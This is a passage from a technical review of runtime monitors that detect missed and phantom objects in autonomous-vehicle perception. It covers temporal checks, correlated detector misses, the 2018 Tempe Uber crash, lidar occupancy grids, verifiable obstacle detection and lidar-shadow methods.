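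inside(id₁) = top(id₁) > c₁ ∧ bottom(id₁) < c₂ ∧ left(id₁) > c₃ ∧ right(id₁) < c₄

Here P is the detector's confidence, id is the identity the tracker assigns, and top, bottom, left and right are the edges of the object's box. In words, if an object has confidence above 0.8 and its box is clear of the picture's edges, the previous frame must contain the same object with confidence above 0.7.

The "inside" condition exempts objects that enter or leave the field of view. Without it, every pedestrian who walked into the picture would violate the rule. The user sets the margin through the constants c₁ to c₄. A wide margin weakens the check on people who step off the kerb, because they often enter the picture from the side. Someone who comes out from behind a parked van in the middle of the picture still violates the rule.

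Suppose a rule requires every confident object in the current frame to appear in the previous one. The detector finds a woman in frames 1 to 5, misses her in frames 6 to 8 and finds her again in frame 9, each time in the middle of the picture with a confidence of 0.9. The rule fails in frame 1 because she appears from nowhere, which suggests that the detector found her late. It holds in frames 6 to 8 because there is no current object to test, then fails in frame 9 when she reappears. Getting an alarm in frame 6 takes the reverse rule, that every confident object in the previous frame must also appear in the current one. If the detector never finds her, both rules hold in every frame.

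Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the tool in a driving simulator with a camera detector and a tracker. In one scene a cyclist crossed a badly lit road after sunset, and in the other a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly stepped out. Evaluating the rule took 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and 540 microseconds with ten, which is fast enough for use on the road. They did not publish how many misses the rule caught or how many false alarms it raised.

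*Failing to Learn* (2017) describes an earlier method for finding missed objects. It tracks a patch of the image from frame to frame instead of extrapolating from the object's last speed, and this can work even when something partly covers the object or the light changes. If the tracker has followed a car into the current frame and the detector reports nothing there, the method marks that place as a candidate miss. A second version looks for objects that the detector found in only one of a stereo camera's two images. A trained classifier then separates real misses from other disagreements. The method improved on rules that use only the object list, because it also uses the image. But every candidate starts from a detection in an earlier frame or in the other camera, so the method cannot propose an object that the detector never finds.

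### When the same object is missed again and again

A detector gets many chances to find a pedestrian, but they are not independent, because the second picture of a woman in a dark coat is almost the same as the first. If they were independent, a detector that misses her in 10 percent of frames would have a 0.1¹⁰ chance, or one in ten billion, of missing her in ten frames in a row.

The table compares three detectors that each miss 10 percent of pedestrians in a given frame. The first misses at random. The second misses in bursts, so that after one miss the chance of another is 70 percent. The third can never detect 1 percent of pedestrians, and misses the others at random in about 9 percent of frames. The figures give the chance that a detector misses the same pedestrian in every frame.

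| Consecutive frames | Random misses | Misses in bursts | 1% of pedestrians always invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 93 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 42 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 248 | 1 in 100 |
| 20 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 8,773 | 1 in 100 |

When misses come in bursts, more frames still help, but more slowly. When some pedestrians are invisible to the detector, the chance of a complete miss never falls below 1 percent, however long the vehicle watches. A test on single frames would give all three detectors the same miss rate.

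Which column applies depends on the cause of the errors. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) consider errors in the position of an oncoming car. They treat errors caused by rain as independent, because the interference changes from frame to frame, but errors caused by the reflectance of the car's surface as dependent, because the surface is the same in every frame. The same reasoning applies to misses, since clothing that reflects little laser light stays dark for as long as the person is in view.

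For the stopped car, the chance of repeated misses depends heavily on whether they are independent. Salvi and colleagues estimate that 23 percent of single camera images contain a hazardous miss, after adding a margin for sampling error. If misses were independent, the chance of fourteen in a row would be about one in 800 million. If one miss meant that all the others followed, it would be 23 percent. Salvi and colleagues make the very cautious assumption that any single miss of a stopped car ahead leads to a crash, so they don't have to choose between these figures.

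Motro and Ghosh built dependence into a tracker. They give each object a hidden property, "detectable" or "not detectable", which can change over time. While an object is not detectable, the detector cannot find it. If d is the probability that it was detectable before the latest frame, and r is the chance of finding a detectable object, then after a miss:

P(detectable | missed) = d(1 − r) / (1 − d·r)

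After a few misses, the tracker therefore treats the object as temporarily undetectable, whereas a standard tracker would treat it as gone. In one KITTI recording, the detector lost a car ahead for three frames, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed laser light. Before the gap, the tracker gave the car a 99.9 percent probability of existing. If the tracker assumes that misses are independent and each has a 5 percent chance, that probability falls to 11 percent after the three frames, and the tracker might well drop the car. If it assumes that misses tend to persist, the probability falls only to 87.5 percent.

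They also modelled persistent phantoms by tracking false detections as objects in their own right. Tests on ten KITTI recordings with 281 vehicles compared the full tracker with versions that each lacked one of the two changes. The score is MOTA, which is 100 minus penalties for misses, phantoms and mistaken identities.

| Detector | Full tracker | Without persistent misses | Without persistent phantoms |
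|---|---|---|---|
| Strong lidar detector | 86.6 | 86.4 | 81.4 |
| Lightweight lidar detector | 74.7 | 73.4 | 60.6 |
| Camera with sparse lidar | 46.5 | 45.7 | 33.4 |

Modelling misses gained 0.2 to 1.3 points, while modelling phantoms gained 5 to 14. One suggested reason for the small gain from modelling misses with the strong detector is that the tracker already accounted for blocked lines of sight, which left few unexpected misses.

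More recent work also finds that misses cluster. *Following the Flow* (2026) compares event-camera detectors for small objects. The older methods detected objects in short bursts, separated by long stretches with few or no detections. The paper therefore measures the longest run of consecutive misses, as a share of the time the object was present, alongside the usual accuracy scores.

For a vehicle, this longest run can matter more than the average. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations of a car following another vehicle. Collisions became rarer as the detector found the vehicle ahead in more frames, but the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

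### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the vehicle's automated driving system recorded.

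The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away, and the system tracked her until the crash, so she was not a missed object in the strict sense. But the system never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
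| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it stopped using her previous positions to predict her path. Without that history it had no speed or direction for her, so it treated her as stationary. When the classification stayed the same for a moment, the system predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along it. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, although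 she had been walking across the road the whole time.

A continuity check could have used this record. Each change of class ended one tracked object and started another in nearly the same place. Chen and colleagues look for this kind of break by linking boxes by position and ignoring class. An alarm based on these breaks would have warned, several seconds before the emergency, that the system's account of the object was unreliable.

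When the system did recognise the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, during which the car covered nearly 19 metres. ATG had designed it to do this whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. The delay gave the system time to verify the hazard and the human operator time to take over. ATG told investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

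Preventing the crash required harder braking than the system's limit allowed, both when the delay began and when it ended. The system was not designed to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The car hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour.

Like a confirmation rule, the delay gave a possible phantom time to disappear, but it also used up time needed to avoid hitting a real person. Its designers relied on the operator to cover that risk. She had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised ATG's inadequate safety risk assessment and its oversight of operators.

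ATG had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while ATG's system was driving, partly to prevent radar interference. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its standard system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three.

After the crash, ATG changed its software to keep an object's position history when its class changes, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake in an emergency without the one-second delay. In ATG's simulation of the same scene, the new software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and braked more than four seconds before the original impact, which prevented the crash. ATG also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 40 kilometres an hour, compared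 with 72 at the time of the crash.

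## Comparing the object list with occupied and free space

A monitor that checks the object list against the lidar points can detect the woman without an earlier sighting, which checks over time need. It only has to find something solid in the lane that no reported object accounts for, without identifying what it is.

### From laser points to an occupancy grid

The motion check of Buerkle and colleagues has a companion check that uses lidar. It divides an area of 100 by 100 metres around the car into 40,000 square cells with half-metre sides. It discards laser points on the road surface or on things the car can pass under, then assigns each remaining point to the cell at its position. Each point raises the probability that its cell is occupied.

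In the classical occupancy grid, a beam is also evidence that the cells it crosses are empty, because a beam that came back from a wall must have passed through empty space to get there. Each cell starts with a 0.5 probability of being occupied, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose that a laser point in a cell triples these odds and a beam passing through divides them by three. One point then raises the probability to 0.75, and a second raises it to 0.9. One beam passing through lowers it to 0.25, and a second lowers it to 0.1. A cell that no beam has reached stays at 0.5.

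The grid therefore separates occupied, free and unknown space. An object list has no entry for either free or unknown space.

### The phantom test and the miss test

Let P(z) be the probability that cell z is occupied. Let c(z, o) be 1 if z lies in the region that reported object o covers, and 0 if it does not. The region is the object's box, enlarged by the known measurement uncertainty and a margin of 0.1 metres. Buerkle and colleagues then define two tests:

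- **Phantom test:** η(o) = the largest value of c(z, o) · P(z) over all cells z. Object o is a phantom if η(o) < 0.8.
- **Miss test:** κ(z) = the smallest value of (1 − c(z, o)) · P(z) over all reported objects o. Cell z belongs to a missed object if κ(z) > 0.8.

A reported object needs at least one occupied cell to support it, and an occupied cell needs at least one reported object to explain it. The invented values below apply both tests to a road with a parked van, a woman the detector missed and a phantom car.

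| Place | Occupancy probability | Reported object | Test value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the parked van | 0.96 | Van | κ = 0 | Explained |
| Where the woman stands | 0.96 | None | κ = 0.96 | Missed object |
| Open road | 0.04 | None | κ = 0.04 | No conflict |
| Region of the phantom car | At most 0.04 | Car | η = 0.04 | Phantom object |

The phantom test checks each object on the list, so an empty list passes automatically. The miss test checks the cells, which exist whether or not the detector reports anything. An empty list covers none of them, so every occupied cell fails the test.

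The comparison works only if the occupancy values come from a source other than the object list. If a program filled the grid with the reported objects, every occupied cell would match an object by construction. A second object list does not remove the problem either. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) compare object lists from a camera detector and a lidar detector inside a safety zone around the vehicle. They tried the monitor on a model car. Such a comparison cannot catch an object that both networks miss, even when the lidar has measured points on it.

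The formulas themselves have two weaknesses. First, a woman who steps out right beside a reported van may stand within the van's enlarged region or share a cell with it. Her laser points are then attributed to the van, and κ is 0. Second, the phantom test treats unknown cells like empty ones, because 0.5 is also below 0.8. If a camera detects the roof of a car behind a hedge and the lidar does not, the test classifies the car as a phantom, and a vehicle that deletes phantoms would turn it into a missed object.

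In their 2021 experiments, Buerkle and colleagues measured how well the lidar check finds position errors. They did not remove objects from the list, but a large position error is a related case because it leaves a listed region without lidar support and occupied cells that no listed object explains. They moved every object further from the car and recorded how large the shift had to be before the check caught more than 90 percent of the errors. The shift was 0.4 metres with 0.2-metre cells and 0.7 metres with 0.5-metre cells. The motion check misses constant offsets of any size. The lidar check has trouble with shifts towards the car, because the displaced region may still overlap the object's real edge, but these errors make the vehicle more cautious.

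On nuScenes recordings, the share of errors caught levelled off at about 90 percent as the shift grew. The researchers attribute the missed errors to objects partly or fully hidden from the lidar. The check took 18 milliseconds on average on a low-power processor of a kind that carmakers could certify for safety functions, well within the 50 to 100 milliseconds between sensor updates.

### Separating obstacles from the road

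Most laser points in front of a car lie on the road. If the monitor keeps them, it reports obstacles everywhere, and if it drops too many, it deletes real ones. The 2021 method assumes that this sorting has been solved. Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Perception*, built a monitor around it, which works as follows:

1. Arrange the laser points of one scan as two images in which each pixel is one measurement. One image stores the distance of the point and the other its height. If two points compete for a pixel, keep the nearer one.
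2. Go up each column of pixels from the lowest beam and calculate the slope between neighbouring points. While the slope stays below 5 degrees, treat the points as road. When it becomes steeper, treat this as the start of an obstacle and use the last road point as the height of the road.
3. Give each point an obstacle score between 0 and 1. Points at road height or above the clearance the car needs get 0. Points clearly above the road and below that clearance get 1. For points just above the road, the score depends on the slope.
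4. Calculate two more scores with neural networks. One network reads the lidar points and estimates how likely it is that an object occupies each spot on the ground. The other labels each pixel of the camera image as car, road, sky and so on, and the score depends on the labels around the pixel where the laser point falls.
5. Keep every point with an obstacle score above 0.9. Keep a point with a score between 0.5 and 0.9 only if one network is confident that it belongs to an object, or if both are fairly confident. Drop all other points.
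6. Turn the remaining points into an occupancy grid and compare it with the object list.

The networks never remove a point that the height rule confidently classifies as an obstacle, so an object missing from their training data cannot be lost just because they fail to recognise it. But they can save only ambiguous points. Any point with an obstacle score of 0.5 or less is removed, regardless of the networks' output.

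The researchers tested the monitor on recordings that the ride-hailing company Lyft published. They considered only the road up to 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to each side, which contained 3,046 labelled objects. The primary detector was PointPillars, a widely used lidar network.

| Detector threshold | Missed by detector | Phantoms from detector | Missed after correction | False alarms after correction | Coverage, at least |
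|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 224 | 4 | 179 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 115 | 4 | 124 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 34 | 45 | 4 | 85 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 | 4 | 62 | 96% |
| 0.8 | 542 | 0 | 4 | 58 | 99% |

At a threshold of 0.3, PointPillars missed a cyclist in plain view. In another scene, changing the threshold by 0.1 made it miss a truck directly ahead. The monitor detected both kinds of error. Its coverage looks worse at low thresholds because the detector makes fewer mistakes there, and a larger share of them are hard cases.

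On its own, the monitor also missed 4 objects and raised 59 false alarms. All four were vehicles largely hidden behind another vehicle that the monitor found. The number of missed objects stays at four even where the detector misses fewest, so the monitor may have rejected some correct reports of hidden vehicles as phantoms. If so, it caught more of the detector's misses than the table shows.

The two networks contributed most to reducing false alarms. When the height rule alone kept every point with a score above 0.5, it missed 4 objects and raised 539 false alarms. When it kept only points above 0.9, it missed 15 objects and raised 41 false alarms. Adding the networks to the stricter setting reduced the misses to 4 and added 18 false alarms.

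The false alarms had ordinary causes:

- Branches hung lower over the road than the clearance the car needed.
- A car ahead threw up spray from a wet road.
- Bushes on the verge reached over the edge of the road, or the map placed the edge slightly wrong, so that the monitor counted the verge as road.

Some of these alarms are defensible, since a car should perhaps not drive through a low branch. Each still counts against the monitor, because a car that braked for every one would be hard to use and might be hit from behind. The results give alarms per set of images, which does not show how often a passenger would feel the car brake for one.

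Several features of the test favour the monitor. Any overlap between a label and an occupied cell counted as a detection. The test images came from the same drives as the training images, which helps the two networks and PointPillars but not the height rule. Above all, the researchers assume that every relevant object is visible and returns laser points. In the Lyft labels, they found that more than 99.8 percent of relevant objects contained more than two points, and the few without any were completely hidden. This check covers only objects that the annotators labelled.

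### Detectors with a stated guarantee

A test on recordings shows how a monitor did on those recordings. For simple geometric methods, engineers can also work out in advance which objects the method must find. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, did this for Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm that contains no neural network. Its first stage separates road from obstacles by a slope rule much like the one in *Safe Perception*:

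1. Take one vertical column of laser points and treat the lowest as road.
2. For each point above it, calculate the slope from the point below: α = arctan(Δz / Δx), where Δz is the difference in height and Δx the horizontal distance.
3. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, mark this point and all points above it as obstacle.

A beam that points down at an angle ξ from a lidar mounted at height H has a height of H − D · tan ξ at distance D. If two beams hit an upright obstacle on level ground, the algorithm always finds it, because the line between two points on a vertical face rises at 90 degrees. If only one beam hits it, the algorithm finds it only if the slope from the last road point to the point on the obstacle exceeds 10 degrees.

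For example, suppose a lidar is 2 metres above the road, its beams are 0.4 degrees apart, and a box 30 centimetres high is 30 metres away. One beam hits the box at a height of 15 centimetres, and the beam below it hits the road 88 centimetres in front of the box. The slope between these points is 9.7 degrees, so the algorithm classifies the point on the box as road. The next beam up passes over the box at a height of 36 centimetres. It would also hit any object taller than that, but a person lying on the road may well be lower.

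Repeating the calculation for all distances gives the minimum height an obstacle needs at each distance for the guarantee to apply. For the main lidar on the cars that recorded Waymo's public dataset, this height is under half a metre at every distance up to 75 metres. Bansal and colleagues simplify it to a straight line, so that an obstacle at distance x is certain to be found if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and settings.

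The guarantee holds under three main conditions:

- Every beam that hits something solid within range comes back strongly enough for the lidar to record it.
- The obstacle is wide enough to catch a beam, which takes about 17 centimetres at 75 metres.
- At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. With a lidar on the roof, this excludes anything closer than 6.7 metres, where the car would need additional, lower sensors.

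Bansal and colleagues checked the result on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo recordings. Of 93,030 labelled objects beyond the minimum distance, 7,565 posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by eye and concluded that the algorithm had found them all. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or out of place, and in 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into several pieces.

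The 7,565 cases are not independent, because the same object appears in many frames. All 10 split detections, for instance, were of the same vehicle. Zero misses therefore don't establish a true miss rate below about 0.04 percent with 95 percent confidence, as they would if the cases were independent. The proof also covers only the road-removal stage. Depth Clustering then groups points and filters out noise to avoid false alarms, and those steps could in principle delete a real object.

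### From guaranteed detection to a speed limit

A guaranteed detection range lets engineers calculate how fast a car may drive and still stop in time. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) runs the algorithm in a second, simpler system beside the car's normal driving software. This system brakes when it finds an obstacle that the main detector does not report and that the car could hit before stopping. It checks for misses in clusters of laser points instead of cells. The system does not try to classify the obstacle, because a car can avoid something without knowing what it is.

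If a is the car's braking rate, L the delay before braking starts and D the distance in which it must stop, then D = vL + v² / 2a, and the highest safe speed is:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Their simulation used the back of a saloon car as the obstacle, a braking rate of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds. The resulting speed limit was 17.71 metres per second, which corresponds to a detection range of about 21 metres. The slowest responses they measured for the safety system added up to 0.048 seconds, which would lower the limit only to about 17.4 metres per second.

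Fog shortens the range of the lidar. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues put the reduction at a factor of 10 in haze and 100 in dense fog. Inserting these factors into their formula gives the following limits for the same car:

| Air | Lidar range | Guaranteed detection range | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 m | 21 m | 64 km/h |
| Haze | 10 m | 10 m | 44 km/h |
| Dense fog | 1 m | 1 m | 13 km/h |

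The limits for bad weather are optimistic because they assume the same braking as on a dry road. Still, the car can use the calculation to decide what to do when its sensors are known to be impaired.

The researchers ran 2,400 simulations in which the car approached a vehicle in its path from different distances and at different speeds. In a third of them, they deleted the vehicle from the main detector's output. Below 17.71 metres per second, the safety system did as well as a car that braked from the first moment. At higher speeds it had more collisions than that car, though it still often stopped in time.

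The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, so it does not apply to a woman who walks into the lane. Braking for her would still reduce the force of an impact. The safety system also stops intervening as soon as the main detector reports the obstacle, even if the car then hits it, because the system can check whether an obstacle exists but not which manoeuvre is best.

Because its only response is a full stop, the earlier design can degrade driving considerably even when the main detector is working correctly, as Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) concede in *Synergistic Simplex*. In the new version, the safety system first sends the driving software the constraint that its plan violates and asks for another plan. It brakes only if the new plan also fails the check. The guarantee still holds because the car carries out only the safety system's own action or a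 plan that has passed the check.

The new version also lets the safety system use lane boundaries detected by a neural network, which safety standards would normally prohibit. Bansal and colleagues determine when this is allowed by tracing the dependencies between components. A lane detector that exchanges no data with the obstacle detector cannot pass on the obstacle detector's misses. The two may still use the same sensor, so a sensor fault could affect both.

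### Watching only the space the car will need

A monitor can also work without the object list. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a research vehicle in Munich. The monitor has its own lidar, mounted low at the front, where it covers ground near the car that the roof lidar does not. It receives only the planned path from the main system and can apply the brakes itself.

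The monitor calculates the strip of road that the car's body will sweep over and discards all laser points outside it. The strip is as long as the distance the car needs to react and stop. On a bend, the outer front corner swings wider than the path of the rear axle, so Pan and colleagues track all four corners along the planned path and take the outermost position on each side at every point.

Points inside the strip form clusters, which the monitor tracks from scan to scan. It brakes on either of two kinds of evidence:

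- **Position.** An object occupies the part of the strip the car needs for stopping, for a set number of scans. If it is already close and blocks enough of the strip, one scan suffices.
- **Timing.** Once the monitor has a reliable speed for the object, it predicts whether the object will still be in the way when the car arrives and whether braking has become urgent. This must hold over several scans.

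The position rule helps when a woman has just appeared, because her position is available at once, while her speed takes several scans to estimate. If she is close enough, the tracker's confirmation delay, which is 0.2 seconds in the earlier example, does not apply.

Pan and colleagues placed a stationary obstacle at the outer edge of the strip in simulated bends, at various speeds and radii. Of the three shapes tested, only their strip detected the obstacle in every trial and prevented every collision. A simple parallelogram detected it too late, and a narrower strip based on two points often missed it entirely. The trials compared areas to search, so they leave open how often the lidar and the clustering miss an object inside the strip.

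Other recent systems use neural networks to estimate occupancy, often from cameras alone, which are cheaper than lidar. *DSOcc* (2025) reports that some camera-based methods wrongly mark nearly 40 percent of occupied cells as empty in an intermediate step, and those cells then receive no image information. *VoxDet* (2025), which uses a single camera, still misses some distant objects because it depends on estimated depth. If such a map comes from the same camera as the object list, both may miss the same pedestrian for the same reason.

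### Driving only into space that is known to be empty

The object list may show nothing on a stretch of road because beams crossed it without hitting anything, because they never reached it, or because they hit something that the detector did not recognise. "No object reported" is therefore a much weaker statement than "observed to be free".

A stricter rule lets the vehicle drive on only if the path ahead is free for its full stopping distance, meaning that a sensor has observed those cells to be empty. In the KITTI recording of Motro and Ghosh, for example, the black car absorbed the laser light, so its cells do not reach the 0.8 that the miss test requires, and the test raises no alarm. But no beams come back from the road around or behind the car either, so those cells remain unknown and the stricter rule keeps the vehicle out of them. This works only if the program does not treat a beam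 that never returned as proof that the road is open.

Not every grid check applies this rule. *Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services* (2026) describes one that models the vehicle as a row of equal discs, enlarges occupied areas by the discs' radius and accepts a planned path if the centre of every disc stays in cells that are not occupied. If unknown cells count as "not occupied", the vehicle may drive into places no sensor has seen. The paper also points out that its grid is static. A cell that is free now may have a pedestrian in it a second later, so the rule also needs an assumption about how fast people and vehicles can move.

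Some robot planners choose a route separately from deciding whether the robot may move along it. In *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026), the robot picks a route by its estimated risk, but a separate gate controls whether it may make the next move. A route with a low overall risk can still cross an unchecked cell, so the robot repeatedly measures the cells it is about to enter.

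*SCOPE* (2026) describes a planner that keeps a robot within free space it has already observed. This requires additional observations, which moderately lengthened the route in scenes where the robot had to move vertically. Even in simulation, cells at the edges of objects switched between occupied and free, which shifted the boundary by one cell at a time and made some safe movements look risky.

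A sensor can also search for free space directly. A light curtain combines a sheet of laser light with a camera and detects only what touches a surface chosen by software. *Active Safety Envelopes using Light Curtains with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Ancha, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) uses one to find the safety envelope, an imaginary wall between the robot and all obstacles, with only free space on the robot's side.

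The device has to place a curtain before it knows where the obstacles are, so Ancha and colleagues place some curtains at random and calculate the probability p that one of them touches an object of a given shape, size and position. The probability that at least one of n curtains touches the object is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For average-sized objects of every class in the KITTI recordings, four curtains gave a probability of at least 90 percent, and eight would give at least 99 percent. Four curtains take 67 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 kilometres an hour travels 56 centimetres.

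The curtains' miss probabilities can be multiplied, unlike those for a detector's repeated misses, because the researchers choose the curtain positions at random, so whether one curtain touches an object doesn't affect whether the next one does. The calculation assumes that the object reflects enough light when a curtain touches it, since none of the curtains would detect a pedestrian whose coat is too dark.

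The random curtains also made up for errors by a neural network that predicts where the envelope will move. In one simulated street scene, the network lost track of two of three pedestrians, and two random curtains detected them again. Without random curtains, the average error of the estimated envelope roughly doubled.

### What defeats these checks

The miss test and the free-space rule fail in different situations. The table shows what each does when the detector reports nothing and the object in the lane is the only unusual thing in the scene. The entries for the free-space rule apply when a beam without a return leaves the cells along its path unknown.

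| In the lane | Laser returns | Miss test | Free-space rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in ordinary clothes | From the pedestrian | Alarm | Vehicle stops |
| Surface that absorbs laser light | None | No alarm | Vehicle stops |
| Clear glass panel | From the road behind it | No alarm | Vehicle drives on |
| Low box, taken for road | From the box | No alarm | Vehicle drives on |
| Spray, no obstacle | From the drops | False alarm | Unnecessary stop |
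| Pedestrian, but the lidar repeats an old scan | From the empty road | No alarm | Vehicle drives on |

Glass can be missing from both the object list and the map of occupied space because the beam passes through it and returns from something farther away, which makes the space look empty. Real glass often reflects part of the light, and its frame usually returns some points, so it is rarely missed completely.

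Errors in estimating the road surface matter more often. *Safe Perception* counts slopes of up to 5 degrees as road, and the slope the lidar measures changes with the gradient and when the car pitches forward under braking. Depth Clustering cannot detect an obstacle whose face rises at 10 degrees or less. Lowering these limits would recover some low objects, but it would also cause bumps and ramps to be misclassified as obstacles.

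In rain and fog, drops close to the car return false points, and beams that lose their energy on the way return none. Missing points also hurt the primary detector. Yatbaz and colleagues list sparse returns and bad weather among the conditions in which lidar detectors, including PointPillars, still miss pedestrians and cyclists. A distant pedestrian with only two points on her is hard for a network to recognise, and two points may not be enough for the grid to mark the space as occupied.

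The monitor in *Safe Perception* uses the same laser points as PointPillars, the detector it checks. It can catch objects that PointPillars fails to recognise, but if the lidar repeats an old scan or a beam fails, both receive the same wrong data. The researchers therefore recommend adding other types of sensor. The Munich vehicle's second lidar protects against a fault in the first, but fog, spray and surfaces that absorb laser light can affect both at once.

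## Occlusion, lidar shadows and regions nobody has seen

The occupancy tests start from laser points that don't match any reported object. A monitor can also use areas with no points, because an object casts a lidar shadow whether or not the detector reports it.

Two systems use this fact. One starts from a reported object and looks for its shadow, while the other starts from a shadow and looks for the object that cast it. Security researchers developed both to protect against attackers who make a detector report phantoms or overlook real objects, but the checks work the same way for ordinary errors.

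### From the object to its shadow

In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) first checked how reliably real objects have shadows. They marked the shadows by hand in 120 randomly chosen KITTI scenes and could identify one for 597 of the 607 labelled objects, including 439 of 444 cars and 41 of 45 pedestrians. The other ten were in places, such as directly in front of a vehicle, where it was unclear which shadow belonged to which object.

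Their monitor, also called Shadow-Catcher, takes each object on the list through these steps:

1. Draw lines on a ground plan from the lidar to the corners of the reported box. The two outermost lines are the sides of the expected shadow.
2. Calculate the length of the shadow, l = d · h / (H − h), where d is the distance to the far side of the object, h its height and H the height of the lidar.
3. Collect the laser points inside this area, up to 20 centimetres above the road.
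4. Turn them into a score. Points near the centre line and close to the object count most, and stray points at the edges count little.
5. If the score is too high, treat the object as a suspected phantom.

If the lidar is 2 metres above the road, a 1-metre-tall child 8 metres away casts a shadow 8 metres long. If the child is a phantom, the beams reach that stretch of road and return points.

Shadow-Catcher was tested on 600 scenes, each with a phantom car, pedestrian or cyclist inserted 5 to 8 metres ahead of the vehicle. It recognised 94 percent of the phantoms and wrongly flagged 6.9 percent of the real objects. It took 3 to 21 milliseconds per object on average.

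They put its effective range at about 10 metres, because the road returns fewer points farther away. In the KITTI recordings, a 2-by-2-metre patch of road returned an average of 1,295 points within 5 metres of the lidar, 288 at 10 to 15 metres and only 10 at 45 to 50 metres. Where so few points are expected, an empty patch is weak evidence of a shadow.

The real objects it flagged usually had something larger behind them, which returned points from inside the expected shadow. Hau and colleagues consider this a minor problem because the larger object passes its own check. But if a woman crosses in front of a moving lorry, the lorry may be gone before the car arrives. If the car deleted her from its list of objects because of the points in her shadow, she would become a missed object.

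Shadow-Catcher can't find missed objects, since every step depends on a reported box.

### From the shadow to the object

Hau, Demetriou and Lupu (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, reversed the procedure:

1. Take the area ahead of the car, 10 metres wide and 30 metres long, and cut a thin layer at road level into cubes with 30-centimetre sides.
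2. Mark the cubes without laser points and group neighbouring ones into patches.
3. Trace the lines from each empty cube back to the lidar and collect all laser points along the way. These points belong to whatever blocked the beams.
4. Remove the points that lie inside reported boxes.
5. Group the remaining points and draw a box around each group. Each box is an obstacle that the detector did not report.

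The researchers tested it on 7,480 KITTI scenes with 10,426 labelled objects in the area ahead. The method matched 10,259 of them (98.4 percent) to a shadow. According to the researchers, the other 167 were at the edge of the area and their shadows fell outside it. The false positive rate was 11.9 percent, which they attribute to things like road dividers and traffic lights. These are real obstacles that KITTI doesn't label, and a map of the road would remove many of these false positives.

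The 98.4 percent comes from a test with all the labels in place, so it does not measure how many of a detector's misses the method would catch. To simulate misses, the researchers deleted labels and measured how well the method located the objects. The boxes it drew were too small. On average, they overlapped the true ones by only 33.2 percent, and their near edges were 1.8 metres off, an error that matters at short range.

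Deleting labels also makes the test easy, because the deleted objects return as many laser points as any others, whereas the objects a detector really misses are often distant or partly hidden.

Speed is the biggest obstacle to using the method on the road. It took 36.5 seconds per scene on average, but a lidar typically produces a new scan every tenth of a second. The researchers suggest using it to analyse recordings for now.

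| | Shadow-Catcher | Shadow search |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A reported box | An empty patch of road |
| Looks for | Points where there should be none | Whatever blocked the beams |
| If the object list is empty | Has nothing to check | Works as usual |
| Finds | Phantom objects | Missed objects |
| Average time | 3 to 21 ms per object | 36.5 s per scene |

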